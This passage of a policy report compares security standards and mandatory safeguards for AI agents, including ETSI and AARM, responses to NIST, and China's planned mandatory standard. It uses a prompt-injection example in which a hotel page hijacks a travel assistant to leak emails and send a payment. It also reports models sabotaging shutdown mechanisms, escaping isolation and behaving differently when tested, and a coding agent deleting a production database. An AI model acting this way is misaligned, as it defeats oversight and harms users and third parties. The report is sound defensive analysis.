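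Independence also depends on who designs the test. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) replaces occasional audits with automated measurement while the system is in use. The provider can assess the results itself or give them to an outside body. A certification body can use either assessment to issue a "living certificate", which its software updates or withdraws as new evidence arrives. In every case, though, the provider decides the scope, turns the requirements into metrics and maintains the measuring system. The travel assistant's provider could report that it logs 99.9% of payments but leave out the important figure, which is how many unapproved payments went through. To address this, the specification has stakeholders review and approve the measurement plan before it takes effect. That will help only if they include someone with the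 expertise and authority to reject the plan.

There may not be enough outside assessors. Benchmarks are fairly easy to scale, since 30,000 one-minute trials take 500 hours of computer time, which a provider can spread over many machines. But red-teaming takes skilled people weeks. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, considers how government could support a high-quality market for outside assessment. In the EU, a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini will work on assessing AI safety and cyber risk. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) says the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before developers deploy high-capability models there. If audits become mandatory before there are enough assessors, products will wait in a queue or get a superficial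 test.

Even a competent and honest assessor can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A model can easily recognise a dummy hotel page with an invented address and a guest called "Test User". The same problem arose with Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Assessors can make detection harder by copying real pages and mailboxes, with the personal details replaced, and can compare the test results with the agent's logs from ordinary use. Testing the payment block directly, as in the draft clause, is safer because the model's behaviour cannot affect the result.

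### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version tested. EN 304 223 recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but doesn't define "major". It does require a new risk analysis when a configuration option is added or changed. A provider could therefore conform by documenting the risks of a change without testing for them.

Small changes to an agent can matter as much as large ones. A developer can add a tool in a few lines of code, and rewording one sentence in the standing instructions can alter how the model treats web pages. If the provider rents its model from another company, the model can change while the provider's own code stays the same, so the provider needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of updates.

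It makes more sense to choose the test according to what the change could have broken.

| Change to the travel assistant | What it could break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Resistance to hidden instructions, and any refusals the provider was relying on | Benchmark and red-teaming |
| Reworded standing instructions | The same, though usually to a lesser degree | Benchmark, plus red-teaming if the security instructions changed |
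| New tool or wider permission | The assumption that the existing rules cover every way to send data or money | Inspection, configuration test and any proofs, then red-teaming of the new combination |
| New policy rules or approval software | The payment block itself | Configuration test and any proofs |
| Newly published attack | The benchmark's coverage | Benchmark, with the new attack added |
| No change for six months | The assumption that attackers have not improved | Red-teaming |

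New tools are probably the easiest to underestimate. If the provider gives the assistant a calendar that can invite outside guests, a hidden instruction could make the assistant paste the stolen emails into an invitation. A rule that covers only the mail tool would not stop this.

ETSI's auditing specification has similar triggers. Some are planned, such as a calendar date or a system update, and others respond to events, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Security anomalies matter most for agents, because a successful attack on one customer is a good reason to retest that version for every other customer using it.

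### Turning provisions into checks

Assessors need agreed checks to reach the same verdict on the same product. ETSI TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*, which techUK described as still in development in January 2026, is meant to supply them for EN 304 223. EN 304 223 describes it as guidance on how to "evaluate and validate AI systems" against the standard's provisions, but lists it only as an informative reference, so a company can claim conformity without using it unless a law or a buyer requires it.

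Its drafters have to make decisions that the standard left open. These are examples of checks they could write for an agent.

| Provision in EN 304 223 | Possible check | What the drafters would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions "only provided as required for functionality" | Remove each permission in turn and run a set of ordinary tasks. If every task still works, the permission was unnecessary | Which tasks make up the product's function |
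| Log system and user actions | Carry out 50 known actions, including some through unusual routes, and look for each one in the log | What a log entry has to contain |
| "Withstand adversarial AI attacks" | Run 3,000 hostile trials from a set the provider has not seen, then a fixed number of hours of red-teaming | How many successful attacks are too many |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Ask for dated results from the exact version in use | Which evaluations count |

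The check on permissions would be the most useful of these for the travel assistant and the easiest to dispute. The mailbox permission passes if the assistant's tasks include finding the conference dates, and fails if the user is supposed to type them in.

ETSI's consumer device standard suggests that one companion specification may not be enough. *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701*, published by Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI), explains that the standard and its companion were too generic for assessors to apply without additions. Agents vary more than consumer devices, so TS 104 216 will probably need similar additions. If each country writes its own, a provider could pass a provision in Germany but fail the same one in France.

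## Which requirements should be mandatory

A test can show that a product meets a provision, but a government also has to decide whether to require it of everyone. Every rule imposes a burden, and most providers already have some commercial reason to protect their customers, so the government needs a further reason to make a provision mandatory.

### The argument for compulsion

The argument has five premises:

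1. Agents can harm people who did not choose to use them.
2. Buyers cannot judge how secure an agent is.
3. Some safeguards work across different designs of agent.
4. An outsider can check whether a product has these safeguards.
5. The harm they prevent is greater than the cost of making everyone adopt them.

If all five hold for a safeguard, the law should require it. Each of them is open to challenge.

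In the hotel attack, the conference organiser's email reaches a thief even though the organiser never chose the assistant. The employer who chose it bears only part of the loss, and so has too little reason to pay for protection. Liability law reduces the need for mandatory requirements but doesn't remove it. A provider that has to compensate its victims has a reason to prevent the harm, even if no rule specifies how. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, considers clear liability the most effective way to get safeguards adopted, and argues that existing tort, consumer protection and computer fraud law already creates it. But liability works less well for thousands of small losses than for one large, visible one. The organiser would have to learn of the theft, trace it to the assistant and find a lawyer willing to sue over one email, and a small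 provider might not have the money to pay.

Buyers can see how well an assistant books hotels, but not whether its mail credential gives it more access than it needs. A provider gains little from security that nobody notices, so cheap and insecure products can drive out better ones, as George Akerlof argued about used cars in 1970. Buyers may also stay away altogether. Riggs and colleagues summarised the replies to NIST's request for information and found wide agreement that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents.

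Buyers' lack of information justifies only a label. If the employer were the only one at risk, the government could publish test results and let the employer choose. But a label doesn't protect the organiser, because the employer can read it and still buy the cheaper product. The case for mandatory requirements therefore depends mainly on harm to people other than the buyer. Buyers' lack of information makes that harm worse, because even an employer who wants to protect the organiser can't tell which product would do so.

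The claim that safeguards work across designs is true of only some safeguards. Errico argues for it on the grounds that every agent, whatever its model or framework, affects the world through actions on tools, so a check on those actions still works when the rest of the agent changes. Some evidence from practice supports this. Chris Hughes, who writes the newsletter Resilient Cyber, observes that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and several other coding agents independently added "hooks", points where software can check an action before it runs. He also cites research in which agents built on leading models complied with policy 48% of the time without an outside monitor and 93% with one. Hughes helps lead the AARM project, so he isn't neutral, but the result is consistent with the experiments on prevention.

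The limit is hard to enforce on agents that operate a screen. Their actions are clicks at positions on a display, and software can't easily distinguish a click that pays a bill from one that closes a window. The payment service would have to apply the limit instead.

Sceptics of checking argue that inspectors measure whatever is easy to measure. A provider can install an approval screen that nobody reads and keep logs that nobody opens. That is a good reason to choose requirements that can be tested by their effects. Errico's test for narrow credentials is to request a read operation and then confirm that the credential issued for it can't write. Paperwork can't change the result. A tester can also confirm that no money leaves without approval, but not that the user read the approval screen carefully, so the law can guarantee only that the agent pauses for approval.

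The premise about costs is the weakest. CCIA (2026), the trade association for computer and communications companies, warns that "overly prescriptive or blanket" regulation could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes". Small companies are the most exposed because they spread fixed costs over fewer customers. If compliance costs a fixed $50,000 per product, a provider with 100 customers pays $500 per customer, while one with 100,000 pays 50 cents. Because there is little published evidence on the costs or benefits of compulsory safeguards for agents, nobody can defend this premise for security requirements in general. It is easier to defend for a particular safeguard that costs little, or for an expensive one that applies only to agents capable of serious harm.

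### Eight safeguards compared

Harm to outsiders and buyers' ignorance depend on the agent, so they help to decide which agents a rule should cover. The other premises supply three criteria for the safeguard itself:

- It works whatever model the agent uses and however the attacker words the attack.
- Any two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same product.
- It costs little, in money and lost usefulness, compared with the harm it prevents.

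A safeguard that meets all three criteria for nearly every agent should always be mandatory. A safeguard whose cost is reasonable only when the stakes are high should be mandatory above a set risk level. A safeguard that attackers can bypass by persuading the agent, or that testers can't assess consistently, should remain a recommendation.

The risk level also needs a definition. Mallah would classify each agent before deployment by its autonomy, scope of authority, potential impact and environment. GenSecAI's *Open Security Standard for Agentic Systems*, a voluntary specification, assigns one of three levels based on six factors, including network exposure and data sensitivity. Schemes like these suit companies that assess themselves honestly, but they also make it easy to justify a lower rating than an agent should have.

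A list of powers is cruder but easier to enforce. In the table below, an agent is above the risk level if its tools let it move money, send confidential data to outsiders, permanently delete data, change who has access to a system, or run code. The travel assistant is above that level, while an agent that only answers questions from a public product manual is below it.

| Safeguard | Works whatever the model and the wording of the attack? | Test | Main cost | Verdict |
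|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | Yes, if the tool accepts limited credentials | Try to write with a credential issued for reading | Adapting older tools | Always mandatory |
| Tools denied by default | Yes | Call a tool that isn't on the list | Updating the list | Always mandatory |
| Isolation | Yes, for programs the agent runs | Try to reach a file and a network address outside the permitted area | Memory, speed and setup | Mandatory above the risk level, for agents that run code |
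| Approval of irreversible actions | Yes | Request a payment and withhold approval | Interruptions, and approvals given without reading | Mandatory above the risk level |
| Stop function | Yes, if it sits outside the model | Stop a task midway, then try the agent's credentials | Half-finished tasks | Always mandatory |
| Action logs | Yes, for actions that pass through the logging software | Carry out known actions and look for them in the log | Privacy, and time spent on review | Mandatory above the risk level |
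| Injection detectors | No | Run a fixed set of attacks, which reveals little about new ones | False alarms | Recommended |
| Red-team score thresholds | No | Hire testers, whose skill affects the score | Weeks of skilled work | Recommended |

Scoped credentials and default denial should be mandatory even for harmless agents, because these safeguards keep them harmless. A provider may describe its agent as read-only when the agent holds a credential that can delete every file in the account. A regulator can't rely on a risk threshold unless something enforces the limits that put an agent below it.

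Some older services issue only credentials that grant full access. The provider can still comply by putting its own small program in front of the service. The program holds the full credential and passes on only the requests that the agent's narrower permission allows.

Every agent should have a stop function, because any agent can malfunction and the function costs little. One reason to keep it outside the model is Palisade Research's finding, cited by Mallah, that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. For higher-risk agents, Mallah also wants monitoring software that can stop the agent itself instead of alerting a person and waiting. Hughes describes an incident at PocketOS in which a Cursor coding agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to reach a stop button. The agent could list the safety rules it had broken.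 A required approval or a credential that didn't allow deletion would have saved the database.

An approval rule has to state which actions count as irreversible, or providers will either ask for approval of everything or decide that almost nothing qualifies. The list could start with payments to new payees, deletion of data that has no backup, and confidential data leaving the organisation. Mallah also suggests staging outgoing actions before they take effect. If an assistant holds each email for ten minutes, the user can cancel it during that time, so a rule could accept a delay in place of approval for less sensitive messages. The delay only helps if the user gets a notice and looks at it.

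For isolation, the law could require that the agent's programs can't reach anything outside a permitted area, without specifying the technology. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of replies to NIST for the Tech Policy Institute, reports that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers. A provider that runs only short, simple scripts may be able to meet the same requirement without virtual machines.

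Mallah would require every agent to keep tamper-evident logs that include the plans it rejected. But agents below the risk level usually do little damage that would need undoing, and their logs may contain private details about the user. Logging plans adds to the privacy risk, and plans are no better as evidence than a model's explanation of its actions. For the product-manual agent, it is enough to recommend logging.

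Injection detectors are still useful as a first filter, but if a law requires one, a provider can present itself as secure once it has installed an approved detector. The provider may also spend money on the detector that would have improved security more if spent on a payment limit.

A compulsory red-team score has a similar problem, because developers will train their models for whichever test the law requires. The score also depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that a model that withstands a weak attacker can fail against a stronger one. Above the risk level, a law could require red-teaming without setting a pass mark. Providers would have to commission the tests and disclose the result, the number of hours and the date.

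### Prevention compared with audit

A regulator with limited staff and political support may have to choose which requirements to introduce first. A simple model helps to compare safeguards that block attacks with records that help people recover from them:

loss = A(1 − p)L(1 − r)

*A* is the number of attacks, *p* is the share that the safeguards block, *L* is the loss from each successful attack, and *r* is the share of that loss that someone can undo using records. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates, and assume 1,000 attacks and a loss of $1,000 from each one that succeeds.

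| Share blocked (*p*) | Share undone (*r*) | Successful attacks | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 | $1,000 |

In the formula, prevention and audit are interchangeable, so cutting successful attacks by 90% saves as much as reversing 90% of the damage. But real losses rarely allow an *r* of 0.9. Suppose half the loss comes from fraudulent payments, of which banks recover 60%, and half from stolen emails, where nothing can be recovered. Then *r* is 0.3, and the loss falls from $100,000 to $70,000. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.93 would have achieved the same reduction without any logs.

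Mallah reaches a similar conclusion without a model. Reversing an agent's actions is technically harder than preventing them, because the mail servers and banks it deals with were not built to undo those actions. So the most practical remedy is to have agents take fewer irreversible actions.

The formula undervalues logs because a record of one attack can help the provider block later ones, which raises *p*. Suppose the 1,000 attacks come from ten web pages, and 100 assistants open each page one after another. With *p* at 0.90, about 100 attacks succeed. If the provider reads the log after each page's first successful attack and blocks that page for every assistant, only about ten succeed, and the loss is $10,000 even if nobody recovers any money. If 50 more assistants open each page before the provider blocks it, about 60 attacks succeed. Most of the benefit depends on reading the log quickly,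 so a duty to keep logs should include a duty to review them.

Some safeguards reduce *L* instead. Scoped credentials may not stop the hotel page from hijacking the assistant, but a credential for one folder exposes fewer emails than one for the whole mailbox. If scoping halves the average loss from a successful attack, it reduces total loss as much as blocking half of the attacks that still get through. Spending limits similarly reduce losses from payments.

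Prevention should therefore come first for harms that nobody can reverse, such as leaked data and deleted files without backups.

### What unverified claims cost

The model so far assumes that the provider's claim about *p* is true. Suppose every provider claims that its product blocks 99% of attacks, but half of the products block only 50%. If the 1,000 attacks are spread evenly, the products that do block 99% let through 5 and the others let through 250. That makes 255 successful attacks instead of the expected 10, and with no recovery the loss is $255,000 instead of $10,000. If every provider instead claimed 90% and the claims were true, only 100 attacks would succeed.

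Suppose inspectors catch four out of five of the false claims, and the providers who made them improve their products to 99%. Only a tenth of the products still fall short, and successes fall to 59. In this example, the inspections are worth up to $196,000. Raising the legal requirement from 99% to 99.9% without inspecting anyone would have little effect, because almost all of the loss comes from products that already fall short of 99%.

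Catching false claims this large also takes few tests. A tester could run 20 attacks and pass any product that blocks at least 18. If the attacks are independent, a product that blocks 99% of attacks will pass 99.9% of the time, and one that blocks 50% will pass about once in 5,000 attempts. Proving that a product blocks 99% would take hundreds of trials, and even those would not cover attackers who adapt. A regulator with a small budget should start with quick tests of many products and save the long tests for agents that could do the most damage.

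Mallah argues that self-assessment alone is not enough and that people with no commercial interest in the deployment should identify its risks. The example supports this for agents above the risk level. For the product-manual agent, the provider's own test and a small chance of an unannounced inspection would probably be enough.

### What respondents told NIST

NIST's request drew more than 80 substantive comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the combination of safeguards respondents recommended most was least privilege, isolation and runtime governance. Several companies and groups, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued that an agent needs at least one fixed enforcement layer outside the model. The most common position overall was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents rather than build a new one.

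Respondents agreed far more about the safeguards than about how much force to put behind them.

| Respondents | Safeguards they favour | What they want from government |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Permissions that expire, full logs, human authorisation of irreversible actions, caps on agents creating other agents | Clear liability, minimum requirements for federal purchases, mandatory incident reports |
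| Foundation for American Innovation | A separate layer of runtime oversight, with limits on the total risk an agent can build up over a long task | A standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, and a common scheme for access to powerful cyber capabilities |
| Identity companies and groups, such as Okta and the OpenID Foundation | A verifiable identity for each agent, narrow authorisation, fast revocation | Guidance that builds on NIST's digital identity guidelines |
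| Trade associations, such as CCIA, BSA and TechNet | Risk-based security practices | Voluntary guidance that does not prescribe particular measures |
| ACT, which represents app developers | Safeguards that small companies can afford | Guidance that does not assume the resources of the largest cloud companies |

Mallah comes closest to arguing that safeguards should be legally required. His filing states nearly every safeguard as something agents or their developers "must" do, but NIST's guidelines are voluntary, so a "must" in them would not bind anyone. His proposals for creating legal pressure are mostly indirect. He wants authorities to clarify existing liability law, which could be done without new legislation, and federal agencies to buy only agents that meet minimum requirements. The clearest new duty he proposes is to report incidents involving agents above a certain capability or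 scale of deployment, since companies have good reasons not to disclose them voluntarily.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also proposes incident reporting, but concentrates on a shared format that would include blocked attempts and contained injections. These reports would help fill a gap in the loss model by letting an authority estimate *p*, which it needs to judge whether a mandatory safeguard is working. If the authority hears only of ten successful attacks, it can't tell whether the safeguards blocked 90% of 100 attacks or 99% of 1,000. The foundation's second proposal is to reserve the most powerful cyber capabilities for users with suitable expertise and controls, which concerns who may use an agent more than which safeguards the agent must have.

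Trade associations mostly oppose mandates rather than the safeguards themselves. The Consumer Technology Association argued for voluntary guidance, citing a forecast that agents could bring in $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030. TechNet asked for a "collaborative, iterative approach" based on practical guidance and real-world testing, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A company can consistently recommend narrow credentials for every agent and believe that a law requiring them would be badly written or soon out of date. Its recommendation is evidence that the safeguard works, but not support for a mandate.

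NIST had asked mainly about threats and security practices, and many respondents kept to those topics, so their silence about legislation doesn't show that they opposed it. Riggs and colleagues report that the roles respondents saw for government included offering implementation guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards.

Commercial interests matter too. Okta sells identity services and wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". The OpenID Foundation, which wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), is a non-profit, but it has maintained identity standards for nearly two decades and would be a natural choice to maintain new ones. Both may well be right, but Autodesk's support for least privilege is more persuasive because Autodesk makes design software and has less to gain from selling the remedy.

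Wallsten and Oh Lam worry that if NIST adopted one company's approach to agent identity, every other company would have to build around it, giving the chosen company a lasting advantage. They don't think any company can currently capture the process, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry.

They also doubt that voluntary standards stay voluntary in practice, because insurers, courts and government buyers may hold companies to them. The trade associations could therefore get the voluntary guidance they asked for, and their members might still have to follow it. With a statute, legislators would at least have to debate which clauses are binding and whom they cover, whereas an insurer can decide that privately.

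### Least privilege in AARM

Surprisingly, least privilege is optional in AARM, Errico's specification for checking an agent's actions, even though many respondents recommended it. AARM has nine requirements, and Errico's paper proposes a test for each.

| Requirement | Level | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Check every action before it runs | MUST | Forbid an action, request it, and confirm that it does not run |
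| R2. Keep the session's context | MUST | Run several actions and confirm that the policy engine receives the history |
| R3. Judge actions against policy and the user's intent | MUST | Try an action from each of the four classes |
| R4. Support all five decisions | MUST | Trigger each decision and confirm the result |
| R5. Produce signed receipts | MUST | Check the contents and the signature |
| R6. Tie each action to an identity | MUST | Act as different users and compare the receipts |
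| R7. Measure drift from the user's request | SHOULD | Run a sequence that gradually strays |
| R8. Export events to security tools | SHOULD | Confirm that events arrive in the right format |
| R9. Enforce least privilege | SHOULD | Request a read operation and confirm that the credential can't write |

A system that meets R1 to R6 qualifies as "AARM Core" and may be called compliant. "AARM Extended" also requires the last three requirements to be met. Errico's "SHOULD" is a little stronger than ETSI's "should", because Errico expects a company that leaves out a recommendation to document why.

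The levels have not changed since the paper appeared in February 2026. The security company Vanta later donated the specification to a foundation under the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which adopted it in April. Version 1.0, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), still marks R9 as a SHOULD, and so does the project's code repository, *AARM*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* lists Errico and Hughes among the chairs of the group, which is still developing the specification. The announced plans for version 2 cover multi-agent systems and long tasks, but don't mention changing the level of least privilege.

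Errico gives no specific reason for the lower level. The paper describes the Extended level as adding "operational maturity features", which fits the export of events better than least privilege. Other parts of the text suggest that least privilege is essential. It is among the objectives a compliant system must achieve for every action, and the paper warns that even perfect checking fails if the agent's credentials are too powerful. Version 1.0 lists over-privileged credentials among the eleven threats a conforming system must address. Yet R9 is the only requirement that would narrow a credential, and a Core system can leave it out.

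R9 has one of the simplest tests of the nine requirements, so difficulty of testing can't explain its lower level. A more likely reason is that AARM software sits between the agent and its tools, while another party often issues the credentials. A company that sells such software can't make a mail service offer narrower credentials. That would justify an exception for services that don't support scoping, but not a lower level in all cases.

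Pierce (2026), in *Observations on AARM v0.1*, argues that AARM should make narrow access the main defence against agents' mistakes, ahead of judging whether each action matches what was intended. Pierce, who has worked on security and AI deployment in US federal agencies, points out that human staff are unpredictable too. A database administrator can be tricked, lose sight of the original task or delete a production database. Employers limit the damage by restricting what the administrator can reach, rather than by installing software to judge whether each command matches the manager's intentions. For agents, analysts could also study past behaviour for dangerous patterns and turn these into fixed rules that give the same answer every time.

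Pierce also gives the best argument against this view. An agent with legitimate access to confidential data might paraphrase some of it and include it in an unrelated message five steps later. No limit on credentials would prevent that, and a fixed rule that could catch it might become as complicated as the judgement it was meant to replace. The hotel attack is a simpler example, because the assistant needed to both read and send mail. Narrow credentials can't replace checks on each action, but this is a reason to require both.

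GenSecAI's specification makes almost the opposite choice from AARM. Least privilege is a MUST at all three of its risk levels. Audit logging is a SHOULD at the lowest level and a MUST at the other two, and logs have to be tamper-evident only at the highest. AARM Core requires signed receipts from everyone but makes least privilege optional. Under the loss model, GenSecAI's choice is better for low-risk agents, because a narrow credential limits every kind of loss, while a receipt helps only with losses that somebody can reverse or that are likely to recur.

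However, AARM's wording is better. GenSecAI requires "the minimum privileges necessary for intended functionality", so testers have to argue about what the product is for. ETSI's permissions clause has the same problem. AARM ties the credential to a single action, which a tester can check in minutes. A regulator could combine GenSecAI's MUST with AARM's test, and allow written exceptions for services that can't issue narrow credentials. If the regulator made AARM Core binding as it stands, the travel assistant's provider would have to sign a receipt for every email the assistant sends, but could still give the assistant a permanent credential for the whole mailbox.

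## China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents

China has decided to introduce a mandatory security standard for AI agents. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) approved the project, "Basic security requirements for AI agent applications", in a notice dated 27 June, and the Chinese press reported it in July. No consultation draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so for now the best evidence of what the standard will require comes from the project's terms, the law on mandatory standards and several related texts.

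### The project

The notice lists 29 planned mandatory standards. Most of the others revise old safety rules for equipment such as milling machines and hedge trimmers. The agent standard is new, has the longest schedule, and is the only one for which the notice also orders an English version.

| Item | Detail |
|---|---|
| Plan number | 20263116-Q-252, where Q marks a mandatory standard |
| Responsible department | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator |
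| Technical committee | TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards |
| Lead drafters | China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company; the China Electronics Standardization Institute; and the national computer emergency response centre |
| Schedule | 18 months, which runs to late December 2027 |

The standard will focus on agents offered to the public, according to a report in a telecoms industry newspaper (Yi, 2026, *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*). China's 2023 rules on generative AI draw a similar line, exempting systems not offered to the public. A travel assistant sold to consumers would therefore be covered, while an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff probably would not. It is less clear whether the standard would cover an assistant that an employer buys for its staff.

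Yi says the standard aims to turn the "red lines" of government policy into technical requirements that companies can implement and testers can check. These requirements would give authorities a legal basis for supervision, testing and decisions about which products may be sold. For example, one policy is that users keep the final decision over what an agent does. A testable version might bar the software from sending a payment until the user has confirmed the payee and the amount. Yi doesn't report who would run such tests. Part of the article reads like publicity for China Mobile, so its account of the standard's scope is best treated as provisional.

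### How a mandatory standard binds

China's Standardization Law, last revised in 2017, provides for mandatory national standards for technical requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet the "basic needs of economic and social management". Requirements to prevent fraudulent payments and data leaks fit easily under property and national security. The last category is broad enough to cover many other requirements, such as labels or limits on content.

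The Standardization Law bans services as well as products that fail a mandatory standard. This matters because many agents run on the provider's servers and the customer never buys a copy. The law leaves most penalties to other statutes. Under the Product Quality Law, a company selling goods that fail a mandatory safety standard can have the goods confiscated and be fined up to three times their value. It is less clear how that would apply to an agent offered as an online service. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, and the CAC may find it easier to enforce the standard under that law.

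Under a 2020 regulation on mandatory national standards, every technical requirement in such a standard must be compulsory and verifiable. The Chinese drafters therefore can't word a safeguard as a recommendation, as ETSI's drafters could. If they consider a safeguard too costly or too hard to test, they have to leave it out or move it to another document. The regulation also normally requires at least 60 days of public consultation and provides for a transition period after publication, so providers are unlikely to have to comply before 2028.

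China has several weaker classes of document, and the press often calls all of them "standards".

| Class | Code | Binding on its own? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | Yes | The planned agent standard |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | No | GB/T 42884, on the security of mobile apps |
| National guidance document | GB/Z | No | GB/Z 185, on connecting agents to each other |
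| Association standard | T/ | No, though members can agree to follow it | T/SIA 065, on agent behaviour |
| Technical guide from a committee or company | Varies | No | Guides on agent security |

Ignoring a GB/Z document is not in itself illegal, but the classes of standard are easy to confuse. Zhu (2026) reports in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* that a deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said the GB/Z 185 series sets an entry threshold for agent technology, which could suggest that it is mandatory.

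These documents could still become binding if the mandatory standard refers to them. GB/Z 185 has seven parts, including ones on agent identity and tool calls. Zhou (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* that another deputy head of the institute said standards on auditing agents and on agent transactions come next. The institute is also a lead drafter of the mandatory standard. If the auditing standard is ready in time, the mandatory standard could require logs and refer to the auditing standard for their format.

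### Are the Implementation Opinions law?

On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other central bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. English accounts leave their legal status unclear. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls them a policy framework, but its commentary says sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and recalls, which sounds like a rule already in place.

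The Chinese original supports the weaker reading. Its title uses 意见 ("opinions"), a common name for policy documents, whereas ministries normally call their binding rules 办法 ("measures") or 规定 ("provisions"). In the bilingual text published by Sinocism, the opening paragraph gives the purpose as carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy and cites no statute as a legal basis. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives the same purpose. Many provisions direct officials to "support", "explore" or "encourage" something, which an inspector can't enforce against a company.

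The Opinions' strongest provision concerns sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide where agents may be used and to apply filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". The power to order a recall therefore has to come from outside the Opinions, possibly from the planned standard. Companies will probably take the Opinions seriously anyway, since the CAC helped to write them and is responsible for the standard.

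The Opinions are most useful as evidence of the standard's content on decision-making. They divide an agent's decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may take alone, but they don't assign particular actions to these groups. The travel assistant could presumably compare hotels alone and would need authorisation to book one. The Opinions leave open whether a user could authorise payments in advance, which a testable standard has to settle.

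The standard may also not fit well with the rest of the policy. The Opinions support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. For everyday entertainment and office work, they favour self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The project approved seven weeks later appears to cover public agents in general, including many of these low-risk agents. The drafters could set a low baseline for all agents or add stricter requirements for those with more dangerous powers. The second option would be better, because even an everyday product such as a travel assistant can spend all the money in a user's bank account.

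### What related texts require

The strictest rule on payments comes from the China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), an association standard on agent behaviour. It covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices that work with other companies' apps. Chinese drafting rules use 应 for "shall" and 宜 for "should", and the payment clause uses 不应, "shall not". An agent shall not carry out operations that affect the user's property or personal safety. An annex gives examples:

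- payments, transfers and financial trades
- changing a password or closing an account
- giving consent or signing electronically
- deleting data irreversibly
- unlocking doors, safes and vehicles

A second annex lists sensitive operations that the agent may perform, including sending email and booking travel without making the payment. When the agent performs one of these by operating another company's app, it must show a reminder and let the user stop it at any time.

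Under these rules the travel assistant could fill in the booking form, but the user would have to make the payment. That would stop the assistant from sending the €150 deposit, though the user could still be fooled into paying it. The email theft would probably succeed, because the assistant would only have to remind the user, not ask for approval, and it sends the messages in a second or two. The ban on payments by agents is easy to test, but it removes a function that many people want. Requiring approval on a separate screen would prevent the same fraud and still let the agent make payments.

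The association's standard is weak evidence of what the CAC will choose. Its drafters were mainly universities, software companies and regional software associations, and did not include any of the mandatory standard's three lead drafters.

In June 2026 the state news site Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published a guide for assistant agents. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (Cao and Xiang, 2026) describes the guide's five security levels, which range from basic compliance to resistance against advanced, persistent attackers. The guide calls for a gateway that limits which tools an agent can use, isolation of the programs it runs, and human review of high-risk operations. In financial services, a person must review every operation that moves money. Testers would use document review, configuration checks and penetration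 tests. The guide also stresses "authoritative" knowledge sources, and the article offers Xinhua's own as an example, so Xinhuanet has a commercial interest in the guide.

TC260, which will oversee the drafting of the mandatory standard, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in 2026. The framework sorts the risks of agents into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty or hijacked planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. It also cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and others that escaped isolation during tests and broke into real systems. Given its concern about these cases, TC260 seems likely to want the standard to include a stop function and isolation.

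Chinese standard setters have also published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* notes that the draft is similar to the planned mandatory standard. The draft is a guide, so its final version won't be binding by itself, but it may show which problems the drafters are already working on.

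### China Mobile's 55 metrics

The most detailed evidence comes from China Mobile, one of the standard's lead drafters. In July 2026, four of its employees submitted *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) to the IETF, the internet standards body. The benchmark defines 55 metrics in four groups: 10 for the model itself, 14 for its interactions, 9 for long-running operation and 22 for basic security such as credentials and logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone updates it. China Mobile is not obliged to carry the metrics over into the mandatory standard.

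The score for each metric is the percentage of test cases the agent passes. The tester takes a weighted average of the scores within each group, then a weighted average of the four group scores. An agent with an overall score of 80 or more is low risk, one with at least 60 but less than 80 is medium risk, and one below 60 is high risk and must go offline.

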